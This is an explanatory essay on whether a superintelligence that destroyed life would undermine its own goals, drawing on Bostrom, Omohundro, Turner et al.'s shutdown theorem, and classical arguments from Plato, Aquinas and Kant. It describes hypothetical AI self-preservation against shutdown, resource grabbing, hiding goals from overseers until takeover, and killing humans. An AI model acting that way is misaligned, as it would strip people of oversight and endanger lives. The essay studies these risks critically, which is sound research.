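# Would a Superintelligence Defeat Itself by Destroying the Life Its Purposes Depend On?

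## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, including planning. Some researchers expect that such a system, if anyone builds one, could kill everybody. One reply is that it would ruin itself in the process. According to this reply, it would need living beings to consume, to keep its machines running, to learn from, or because its goals were about them, so destroying them would leave it without the means or the reason to continue. Opponents answer that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to survive, gather resources and replace whatever it depends on, so it might do perfectly well in a world without life.

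Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a relevant story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Scott Alexander's *Book Review* retells. A company trains a chatbot, Mink, to keep its users chatting. In the simplest version, which Yudkowsky and Soares offer as a toy example, Mink becomes superintelligent, cages people, and forces them to talk to it day and night and say how delightful it is. In a more complicated version, Mink turns out to prefer synthetic chat partners to real ones. It kills everyone and spends the rest of time talking to AIs it has designed to be perfectly engaged. In another version, certain strings of nonsense text set off Mink's engagement detector more strongly than any conversation, so its synthetic partners send it nonsense forever.

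The book invents these scenarios to show how far a goal can drift from what a company meant. The version of Mink that needs people keeps them alive, in horrible conditions, and the version that kills them has stopped needing them, so neither defeats itself. A self-defeating superintelligence would have to need living beings, be unable to replace them, and destroy them anyway.

### Goals and intelligence

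A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses filing tax returns as a human example of an instrumental goal. Hardly anyone has a drive to file a tax return, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with everything else they want. Bostrom also argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give systems reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, including survival.

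Yudkowsky and Soares discuss why a chatbot might end up with a final goal that its makers never intended in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, a page on their book's companion website. Suppose a company trains an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours, or approving looks from the owner, and any of these preferences would get the barn painted. As evidence that such gaps occur in practice, they cite human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who were mostly uninterested when sperm banks offered them the chance of hundreds of children. This shows that a drive can differ from the target that shaped it, but not how often this will happen in AI systems, or how badly.

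Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could be superb at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and Bostrom is explicit that it doesn't make any particular one easy to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist.

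Under the thesis, we can't assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would see that a dead world is pointless and refuse to create one. Bostrom points out that even if there are moral facts, and fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, a system might plan flawlessly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

One exception he allows is a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Conduct is self-defeating when it makes the agent's own final goal fail, whether or not the agent survives. This mind gets what it wanted, so it isn't self-defeating. But by allowing the exception, he concedes that pursuing a goal can ruin the abilities used to pursue it. The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't determine whether destroying life would do that to a superintelligence.

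### Malice, need and indifference

In this question, a predator is any system that needs its victims, whatever it feels about them. Needing victims is different from wishing to harm them. A torturer does both, while a farmer only needs the animals. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, observes that people keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave the species.

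An indifferent system has neither the wish nor the need to destroy living beings. It destroys them because they are in the way, or because it is using the planet for something else. Yudkowsky's often-repeated line is that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

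Most writers on AI risk worry more about an indifferent AI than a hostile one. Eden, who spent several years collecting the arguments for and against, concluded that nearly all serious accounts reject the hostile robot of films. He also dismisses the scenario in *The Matrix*, where machines farm human bodies for electricity, arguing that a body yields about as much as a potato and costs much more to farm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise treats "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question, since a system can be catastrophic without being conscious or hostile.

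A proof that predators ruin themselves by killing off their prey would not address the most common worry, which is about an indifferent system whose goals don't depend on its victims surviving.

An indifferent system may still make use of living things. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that an AI would burn the biosphere for energy. He recalls that a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy that the same area collects from a day of sunlight, though he warns that he hasn't checked the calculation in years. In his account the AI also takes the sun's energy, and the biosphere is a quick boost along the way. A system that uses living things depends on them only if it has no substitute, meaning anything else that can do for it what they did. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers collapsed once people had cars.

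### Four ways to depend on life

A system depends on life for supply when it consumes or exploits living beings to get something it uses, as a predator does with its prey. "Life" here can mean people, as in *The Matrix*, or the whole biosphere, as in Soares's bonfire example.

Dependence for upkeep means that people have to power, repair and replace the machines. A pseudonymous forum essayist, A. Nobody, thinks the only realistic way for humans to survive a superintelligence is as its caretakers. "Life" in this version means mainly people, and the rest of the biosphere matters only because people have to eat. Human survival alone wouldn't guarantee that upkeep. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, even comfortably, with no say over the future. An AI that relied on chip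 factories would be in trouble after a collapse even if many people were still alive, but under disempowerment it might have all the technicians it needed.

Dependence for learning means that a superintelligence needs living beings as a source of data, ideas or novelty. It could need people for their conversation and inventions or, if it were interested in biology, every species on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the need would last. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* they grant, for argument's sake, that a superintelligence would benefit from diverse advice, but reply that it could get more diversity by designing many AI minds than by consulting humans. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they argue that even if it found humans fascinating, it could probably do something more interesting with the same matter, or just keep records.

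All of these are instrumental. The system needs life for the sake of something else, so a good enough substitute would end the need. Dependence of content is different because the final goal is itself about living beings, and the system can't achieve it without them. How the goal defines those beings determines whether animals count as well as people, and whether an imitation will do. Synthetic partners would be ideal for Mink if its goal is only conversation, but useless if its goal is conversation with humans. A company could easily train a system without ever finding out which of these goals it has.

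### Three senses of "stable"

Saying that a life-destroying superintelligence would be stable might mean that it would go on existing, keep the same final goal, or go on achieving that goal. One of these can be true without the others. Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to preserve its final goals, since it's more likely to achieve them later if it still has them. He adds that for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies, preserving goals may matter more than the survival of any one machine. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, stresses that Bostrom supposes only that a superintelligence *could* have overwhelming and "dynamically stable" final goals.

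Bostrom also lists cases where an agent would change its goals on purpose. For example, it may delete part of a goal if that part takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely ever to matter again. A goal about living beings seems to fit that description in a world that has none and no prospect of any, and a system that deleted it would last by giving up its original purpose.

The table shows how these distinctions apply to five imagined systems once the life in question is gone. All but the last are assumed to be self-sufficient, meaning their machinery could maintain and reproduce itself if every human died.

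| Imagined system | Dependence on life | "Life" means | Still exists? | Same final goal? | Still achieving it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maker | Supply at most, with many substitutes | The whole biosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smile maximiser | Content | People | Yes | Perhaps | No, unless artificial faces count |
| Torturer | Content | People, and animals that can suffer | Yes | Perhaps | No, unless it can make new victims |
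| Curious explorer | Learning | The whole biosphere, people included | Yes | Yes | In part, since it can study other things |
| AI run by human technicians | Upkeep | People and their industry | Until something vital breaks | Until then | Until then |

Only the AI that relies on technicians stops running. The smile maximiser and the torturer may keep running with nothing to do, which is a kind of failure relative to their own goals.

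### The bare argument

Stated as barely as possible, the case for self-defeat is this:

1. The system's purposes depend on life.
2. The system destroys life.
3. So its purposes fail.
4. So the system ends.

The step to line 3 is sound if the dependence is real at the time of the destruction and no substitute exists. The step to line 4 isn't sound as it stands, because it needs a further premise, that a system whose purposes have failed will cease to exist. Nothing said so far supports that premise in general. The AI that relies on human technicians does stop, but only because nobody repairs it, and it would stop even if its purpose were being fulfilled. In the other cases, the most that follows is that the system has lost a reason to keep itself going, and it might still keep running. Someone could design a system to shut down when its goal becomes impossible, but that would be a fact about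 the design and would have to be shown separately.

Lines 1 and 2 are also in tension. The more a system needs living beings, the more reason it has to leave enough of them alive, and a superintelligence is supposed to be good at foreseeing the consequences of its actions. This is why the Mink that needs people cages them. The argument's defenders have to explain why a capable planner would still destroy the life it needs. Bostrom allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain, so it might reason badly about this. It might also care little about what happens later, or lose control of a process it started. But each of these explanations requires an extra assumption about the system.

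Even if a superintelligence would defeat itself, that might not protect anyone. If the system foresees the loss and spares what it needs, some people may live, under whatever conditions suit it, but the system hasn't defeated itself. If it doesn't foresee the loss, it may well defeat itself, but the victims die at line 2 of the argument and the failure comes at line 3. Self-defeat can protect people only if the damage to the system comes while the destruction is still under way. An AI that lost its repair crews in the first weeks of a catastrophe, and couldn't manage without them, might stop with most of humanity still alive. An AI that wanted people to torture would run out of victims only after everyone was dead.

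## The old argument that evil destroys itself

Long before anyone worried about AI, philosophers claimed that evil undermines itself. Plato argued that thoroughly unjust people can't get anything done, Aquinas that a completely evil thing couldn't exist, and Kant that evil people frustrate their own plans. If any of these claims held for every possible agent, it would hold for a superintelligence too.

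### Plato's thieves

In Book I of the *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930), Socrates argues with Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric who thinks that injustice pays. Thrasymachus isn't much interested in pickpockets. He admires the man who is unjust on a grand scale and subdues whole cities. Socrates' reply (351b to 352d) runs roughly like this:

1. If the members of a city, an army or a gang of thieves wrong one another, they can't accomplish anything together.
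2. This is because injustice breeds hatred and faction wherever it appears.
3. It has the same effect between two people, and inside one person.
4. So a completely unjust person would be at odds with himself and unable to act.

Socrates concludes that when unjust people succeed at something together, they must have been only half corrupted, with enough justice left to keep them from wronging each other.

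Line 1 is hard to deny. McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, reconstructs the part of the argument about groups and judges it sound. It holds that whatever makes joint action possible is stronger than whatever prevents it, and that justice makes it possible while injustice prevents it. But he points out that this shows only that justice is useful, and that it is useful to any group, including a criminal one. Weiss concludes in *Socrates and Thrasymachus on Perfect and Imperfect Injustice* that a gang is unjust because of how it treats outsiders, and that fair dealing among its members makes it better at mistreating them.

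The argument doesn't show that a thousand AI systems would fail if they were loyal to one another and cooperated to kill everybody. Socrates would infer from their success that they had been treating each other decently. An AI with human accomplices would likewise have reason to treat them well while it needed them, but this wouldn't protect people whose cooperation it didn't need. The systems might turn on each other afterwards, but that would need a separate argument.

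Socrates needs line 3 to extend the argument to a single agent. Weiss suggests that he brings in the individual because he would otherwise have no answer to the tyrant who acts alone, whom Thrasymachus admires. The single agent is also the case most like a superintelligence, but Socrates barely defends line 3. He asks whether injustice would lose its force inside one person or keep it. Thrasymachus, who has already said he will nod along as one does with old women telling stories, answers, "Have it that it keeps it." Socrates treats this as agreement and moves on.

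Thrasymachus should have objected that the thieves in the gang wrong one another. The equivalent in a single person would be parts of his mind wronging one another, not the whole person wronging other people. A tyrant with a divided mind may well be ineffective, but Socrates hasn't shown that being a tyrant divides a person's mind.

A superintelligence might have conflicting drives if its training happened to produce them, and this could save lives if it kept sabotaging its own plans as a result. But a kind system could have the same problem. The paperclip maker has one final goal, and killing people for their atoms doesn't give it another goal that conflicts with the first.

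Plato doesn't seem to have thought that injustice kills the unjust, either. In Book X, Socrates argues that the soul is immortal because it survives injustice, one of its natural evils. His key premise, as LibreTexts' *An Argument for the Soul's Immortality* states it, is that if a thing's own natural evil can't destroy it, nothing can. Glaucon, his conversation partner, remarks that injustice kills other people when it can but leaves the unjust person very lively.

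### Evil as a lack of good

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas had different opponents, who believed that the world had two first causes, one good and one evil. In *The Cause of Evil*, question 49 of the first part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that there can't be a supreme evil. The argument relies on the theory of evil in the question before it, *The Distinction between Good and Evil*:

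1. Whatever exists is good insofar as it exists. (Good is whatever is desirable, and everything desires its own being and perfection.)
2. Evil isn't a thing in its own right. It is the lack of a good that something ought to have, as blindness is the lack of sight in an animal.
3. A lack has to be a lack in something, and by line 1 that something is good.
4. A completely evil thing would have no good left in it, so the evil would have nothing to exist in. It would destroy itself.

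Aquinas credits line 4 to Aristotle's *Ethics*. Augustine had described the idea more vividly some eight centuries earlier in his *Enchiridion* (excerpted in *Practical Philosophy*, part of an anthology of medieval texts). When a wound heals, Augustine says, it stops existing rather than moving somewhere else. Corruption that completely consumed the thing it was corrupting would stop existing too.

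"Good" is a technical term here that covers existence, structure and power as well as kindness. The introduction to *Practical Philosophy* explains that a thing can be good insofar as it exists without being good in the ordinary, unqualified sense. A superintelligence that had killed everyone would still have a great deal of good in it in the technical sense, because its hardware would be intact and its planning superb. Line 4 would not apply to it, since that line is about something with no good in it at all.

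Aquinas's own examples suggest that destructive things can do well. The more perfect a fire is, he says, the more thoroughly it destroys whatever is contrary to it, so the harm comes from the fire's perfection and not from a defect. The harm is also incidental, because the fire "aims" only to produce more fire. He thinks it is wrong to call fire evil by nature just because it burned down a poor man's house. He also notes that a lion couldn't stay alive without killing the ass. An indifferent AI that used up the planet for its own projects would be much like the fire.

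Aquinas treats agents with a will differently. When one of them does wrong, he puts the fault in the will, which has failed to follow its own rule. If a superintelligence has a will in his sense and does wrong, he would say something is wrong with it. But he also says a bad act of will comes from a rational creature that is good by nature, so the fault needn't make the creature any weaker.

He also argues that evil doesn't totally consume the good, so it need not eventually run out of good to spoil. If you put more and more opaque objects between the sun and the air, the air becomes less and less able to receive light, but it is still air and still transparent by nature. He thinks sin affects the soul's capacity for grace in the same way, shrinking it without limit but never removing it, so something could go on getting worse forever.

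Evil does destroy itself under this theory if we locate the evil in the victims instead of the AI. If the AI kills every living thing, their suffering stops because nobody is left to suffer, just as Augustine's corruption stops when it has consumed its host. But the AI survives, and it would have lost something only if it wanted the suffering to continue, as the imagined torturer does.

### Kant's evildoers

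Immanuel Kant's argument is the closest of the older ones to the modern claim, and it describes self-defeat in the strict sense. In *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, the first appendix to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, he writes that moral evil is by its nature "opposed to and destructive of its own purposes", especially in dealings between evil people, and that it therefore gives way to good, though only slowly.

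Kant asserts this more than he argues for it, so any list of premises has to be a reconstruction from the rest of the appendix. His targets there are politicians who regard morality as mere theory. He describes their working maxims: seize power first and justify it later, deny that the consequences are your fault, and set your rivals against each other. He calls the international law that such people produce "a word without meaning", because they sign treaties while secretly planning when to break them. So the argument might be:

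1. Evil agents pursue their ends by force, fraud and broken promises.
2. The agents they deal with do the same.
3. So none of them can rely on agreements, and they obstruct or destroy one another.
4. So they tend not to get what they wanted, and people gradually come to prefer principles of right.

Line 2 is false of a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with no rival able to challenge it. A singleton has no use for treaties, and nobody can cheat it. Kant's word "especially" leaves room for evil to frustrate itself in other ways, but he doesn't say what they are. His argument is stronger for the period before an AI became a singleton, when it would still be dealing with people and perhaps with other AIs. An AI known for breaking its word would have trouble getting help, but it could keep its word until it no longer needed help.

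Line 4 requires survivors. Kant writes of warring nations that, although the perpetrators destroy one another, enough of the human race remains for the game to continue "into the remotest ages", so that posterity might someday take warning. Enough people have survived every human war so far, but if an AI killed everyone, there would be no posterity to warn. Even if some people survived, a correction that takes ages would come too late for those alive at the time.

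Kant also thought that evil agents could avoid ruining each other. In a supplement to the same essay, *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he says that even a race of devils could solve the problem of founding a state, provided they were intelligent. They would need institutions that made their selfish drives keep each other in check. So for Kant, intelligence can help bad agents avoid the ruin he elsewhere expects from evil, which counts against the hope that a very intelligent AI would be especially prone to it.

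### Cannon's question

The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon (2010) applied a version of the argument to AI in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*. He was responding to a talk by Joshua Fox, who had argued that superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence. Fox and Carl Shulman also made this case in print, in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010). According to LessWrong's summary of the paper, benevolence is useful to an AI only while people are roughly as powerful as it is, since a much more intelligent system wouldn't care about the rewards and punishments people could offer.

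Fox gave the example of how people treat horses, and Cannon answered that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. The movement's growth shows that the powerful can come to care about the weak. But horses didn't cause that growth by becoming better at rewarding or punishing people, so Fox's point about what benevolence is useful for still stands.

In his main objection, Cannon asked whether a superintelligence could succeed at a goal such as winning chess games or wars, making money or curing cancer if pursuing it eradicated the context that made the pursuit possible. He also asked whether a system that defeated itself in this way would really be a superintelligence. He thought the answer was "not at all clear".

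The second of these questions is partly about how we define "superintelligence". We could define it to exclude any system that wrecks its own goals, but such a system would be no less dangerous. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, notes that an AI might be able to overpower humanity just by being better than people in some strategically important domains. Such a system could be good enough at hacking or weapons design to kill everyone and still be bad at judging what it would want afterwards.

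Cannon also doubted that an inflexible system would count as intelligent. He pointed out that people have competing goals, and so do existing computer programs, which adjust their behaviour to the context. But a chess program constantly changes its moves without changing what counts as winning. A system can be flexible about means while its final goal stays completely fixed, and under the orthogonality thesis that goal could be almost anything.

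Dung adds that a superintelligence could be able to reconsider its goal and still have no motive to change it, for Bostrom's reason for preserving goals. He also mentions video-game AIs that learned to move in circles indefinitely because this collected reward. They were very good at getting the reward but bad at playing the game as its designers intended.

This isn't conclusive. Dung acknowledges that people revise their deepest aims, but suggests that an AI's final goal may be more like our drive to breathe, which we don't revise. He also leaves open whether developers could train the full range of a superintelligence's abilities no matter which reward they used. If they couldn't, being that capable would rule out some goals.

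Dung's reply concerns whether the goal is sensible, which is separate from Cannon's question about context. Even a silly goal can be achieved only under certain conditions, and a good planner should notice if it is about to destroy them. How much this matters depends on exactly what the goal is. A system whose goal is to win one war can wipe out the enemy and be finished, but one whose goal is to keep winning wars will need more enemies. If "curing cancer" means only that no cancer exists, killing every patient would achieve it, but if it means that the patients recover, killing them makes it impossible. A system told to make money might aim for what people will give it in exchange, or just for a higher number in an account, which it could keep increasing in an empty world.

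So Cannon's question is a real difficulty for goals that require living beings to survive and that no substitute can satisfy. But a superintelligence with such a goal needn't fail. If it wanted to keep beating human beings at chess, it could keep some of them alive and make them play, like the Mink that cages people.

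## Why almost any goal favours survival and resources

Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's website, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. Even this seemingly harmless goal gives the robot a reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. This is true even if nobody programmed it to fear death. The robot also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would improve its play. If other chess programs count as good players, it doesn't need human opponents.

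Opponents of the self-defeat argument expect the same reasoning to apply to almost any goal.

### Four instrumental goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an urge that the system feels. In his version, the system only has to notice that something would help it achieve its goals.

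Survival is the simplest case. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can often make success more likely if it still exists later, so it has a reason to try to survive. Bostrom points out that this applies even to an agent that places no value on its own life. But it doesn't apply to every agent. An agent whose task ends on Friday has no such reason to survive until Saturday, and one that expects a successor to do the job better has a reason to let itself be replaced.

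Bostrom's argument for preserving final goals is similar. Omohundro adds that almost all systems will protect whatever they use to measure success, presumably because a corrupted measure would mislead them. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that keeps missing out on deals because nobody trusts it. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others check that it had.

The argument for self-improvement is that an agent that predicts and plans better is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is. Omohundro expected goal-seeking systems to model their own operation and then redesign themselves. He thought the redesign would also lead them to clarify their goals and represent those goals as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score.

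Resources are useful for similar reasons. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, a summary of Omohundro's work, notes that any AI has limited time, space, matter, energy and computing power, and gets more of what it wants by using them efficiently. Acquiring more of them also helps. *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, quotes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) on a system that only wants to calculate the digits of pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the system could always use more computers. Bostrom thinks that in many situations even this system would have reason to acquire "an unlimited amount of physical resources" and to eliminate potential threats.

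None of the four goals is about living beings. A system could pursue all of them on a dead planet, as long as its machines worked without people.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would kill people for both resources and safety. People often suggest that such an AI would leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids, since the Earth has so little energy compared with the rest of the universe. Soares replies that it could mine asteroids and also burn the biosphere, which would be worthwhile as long as it yielded more energy than it took to collect. Even a small early gain might matter to a very ambitious system, because distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach as the universe expands, and a faster start would let it reach more of them.

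His argument from safety is that a species that has just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to take people apart than to protect everything it owned from whatever they built next.

The argument from safety is incomplete, because killing everyone isn't the only way to stop people from building a rival. An AI could instead destroy the chip factories and keep watch. Greater capability would make this easier, just as it would make killing everyone easier. The argument from resources doesn't have this problem, but it works only if the AI places almost no value on living things. If it cared about them even slightly, it might spare the Earth, which is a tiny part of what it could have. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, and keep caring as it grew more capable, would be almost as hard as getting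 all its goals right. Instrumental convergence doesn't settle whether he is correct, since it concerns what a system would do to achieve its goals, not how hard it is to give a system particular goals.

In both of Soares's arguments, the AI destroys only what it doesn't need. If he is right, this destruction kills people but leaves the AI better off by its own standards.

### A theorem about shutdown

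In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this reasoning. Their model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. They keep the states and actions fixed and ask what optimal policies tend to do as the rewards vary.

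Suppose an agent can either accept permanent shutdown or refuse it and go to any one of three rooms, where it will stay forever. Each of these four endings has its own reward. All we know about the rewards is that they are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero and each ending is equally likely to have the highest reward. If the agent cares only about where it ends up, the probability that it should refuse shutdown is therefore 3/4. With 99 rooms, the probability is 99/100.

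The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be random. Any four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 5 and 10, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. When Turner and colleagues claim that "most" reward functions favour something, they mean most of the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Their proofs rely on the fact that whenever shutdown is the best ending, exchanging its reward with a room's makes the room best, so shutdown is never best in a majority of the assignments.

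They also define the power an agent has in a state *s*, using an average over possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the total reward that the best policy earns starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent outside the three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

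The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to settle permanently in any one state that we pick in advance. They might enter most states and leave again, but they cannot leave shutdown, so they tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's usual score. The argument depends on the agent valuing later rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent considers only its next step, and having more options later makes no difference.

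The proof covers only optimal policies in finite models. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, although they expect their main conclusions to generalise. They conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, though they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking power leads to disempowering other agents. So the proof supports the claim that an AI would avoid shutdown much better than the claim that it would kill anyone.

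### Are trained goals like shuffled goals?

The figure of three in four counts every assignment of rewards equally, but AI companies don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some assignments may be more likely than others in practice. In their discussion, they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner's later doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers the results about optimal policies in one chapter and learned, real-world policies in the next.

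In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) supports this objection with an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have had them the other way round. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning his values favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligence with good but imperfect training could reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity.

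He also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move around in this network but never leave it. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so we could make dangerous agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, we give up the idea that we can predict what agents will do by counting states.

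This is a good objection to counting, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's informal argument. The paperclip maker avoids shutdown because it expects fewer paperclips if it isn't running, and it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason. We only need to count states when we don't know the goal.

### Useful things that nobody pursues

Gallow and Thorstad object to the step from "this would help the agent" to "the agent will pursue it". Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values his time more. Thorstad could use the money from a bank robbery, but he doesn't rob banks because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world, and Thorstad adds that pursuing some power is very different from pursuing enough to disempower humanity forever.

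One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something you don't want, so anyone who says the downsides would be small is assuming something about the system's desires. This answer seems to overlook that, whatever a system wants, the effort it puts into one plan isn't available for another, and a more capable system needs less effort for the same plan. But he is right that the system might object to a plan for some other reason, such as the harm it would do to people.

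Thorstad suspects that advanced systems would object. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise the acceptable answer, which is some evidence against the idea that an AI would take every instruction literally. It is weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system with bad goals would have reason to give the same answer, and Thorstad himself mentions that misaligned agents may have an incentive to deceive people about their goals. Researchers have also reported signs of self-preservation in tests of recent models, though *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that substantially more evidence is needed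 to show that advanced systems would be catastrophically difficult to shut down.

Gallow's main argument is formal. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are randomly selected from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others. He finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He doesn't find a general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. For example, if Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the delivery.

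This conflicts with Turner and colleagues less than it seems to. An agent that is shut down makes no more choices, so Gallow's third bias will often favour survival in a particular decision. The third bias can also conflict with the first, because keeping options open leaves more to chance. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of the two would be stronger in a commenter's example. He also said he could see someone objecting to the way he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires.

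Our question is about a superintelligence that has destroyed life, so random desires are the wrong ones to consider. A system that only wants to fetch milk is unlikely to destroy life. One that uses up the planet for resources probably has a large, long-term goal, which gives it reason to survive. The exceptions are a system that destroys life by accident and one whose goal is for everything to end, including itself. Thorstad's doubts about whether an AI would seize power over humanity don't support the self-defeat argument either. They are reasons to doubt that the system would destroy life, not reasons to think it would fail afterwards.

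Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he concludes that the claim may not help us predict much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would presumably include a superintelligence able to wipe out life on Earth.

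### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler dispute only the claim about preserving goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, but they deny that abandoning one is irrational. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If an agent abandons the goal of making paperclips, it was taking the means to that goal before the change and no longer has the goal afterwards, so it never fails to meet this requirement.

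One reply is that the agent decides whether to change while it still wants paperclips, and by that standard changing is a bad choice. This reply works for an agent that judges whole futures by its present goal, but not for one that considers only its next step. Which kind a real system resembles depends on how its developers built it. Gallow's analysis supports the traditional view on this point, since one of the three biases he finds is towards preserving desires. Even if Southan and his co-authors are right, an agent that dropped its goal could still exist with a different one.

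Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Bostrom states the thesis in terms of raising the chances of success. On that account, the imagined smile maximiser has a reason to survive only while there is some chance of more smiles. If people are extinct, artificial faces don't count, and it can't bring people back, then surviving doesn't raise the chances of success. Convergence then gives it no reason either to continue or to stop.

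### Protection until a substitute arrives

If an AI seeks to survive and would break down without human technicians, it has a reason to keep them alive and to preserve the farms, power stations and factories they depend on. The better it plans, the less likely it is to kill them by mistake. But that reason doesn't extend to everyone else, and it disappears once the AI has a substitute for the technicians.

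An AI that depends on people for repairs also has a reason to look for a substitute for them, because people who can repair a machine can usually switch it off. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that an AI with a strong goal of self-preservation might rationally end its dependence on people and then make sure they could never disable it, in the extreme case by killing them all. Until then, it could hide its goals and gain power by hiring people, influencing leaders or hacking infrastructure.

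Bengio and colleagues accept that people might reach a deal with such an AI while it was useful to them and too weak to overpower them. But they think the deal would probably last only until the AI could take over. Deals between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight, as with two countries that could destroy each other with nuclear weapons. A much stronger AI would not have to fear losing. They compare such an AI to an invasive species that outcompetes native ones, since companies are designing AI to do what people do.

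Bostrom's exception about trust suggests how a deal could last longer. If the AI adopted keeping its word as a final goal, it would go on protecting people after it stopped needing them. But people would have to be able to tell a real change of goal from a fake one, and the AI would have to make the change while it still had something to gain from their trust.

How long the protection lasts depends on what the system needs from people. Its need for technicians might protect them for years or decades, until machines can do their work. A goal that only real people can satisfy could protect some people for as long as the system keeps that goal.

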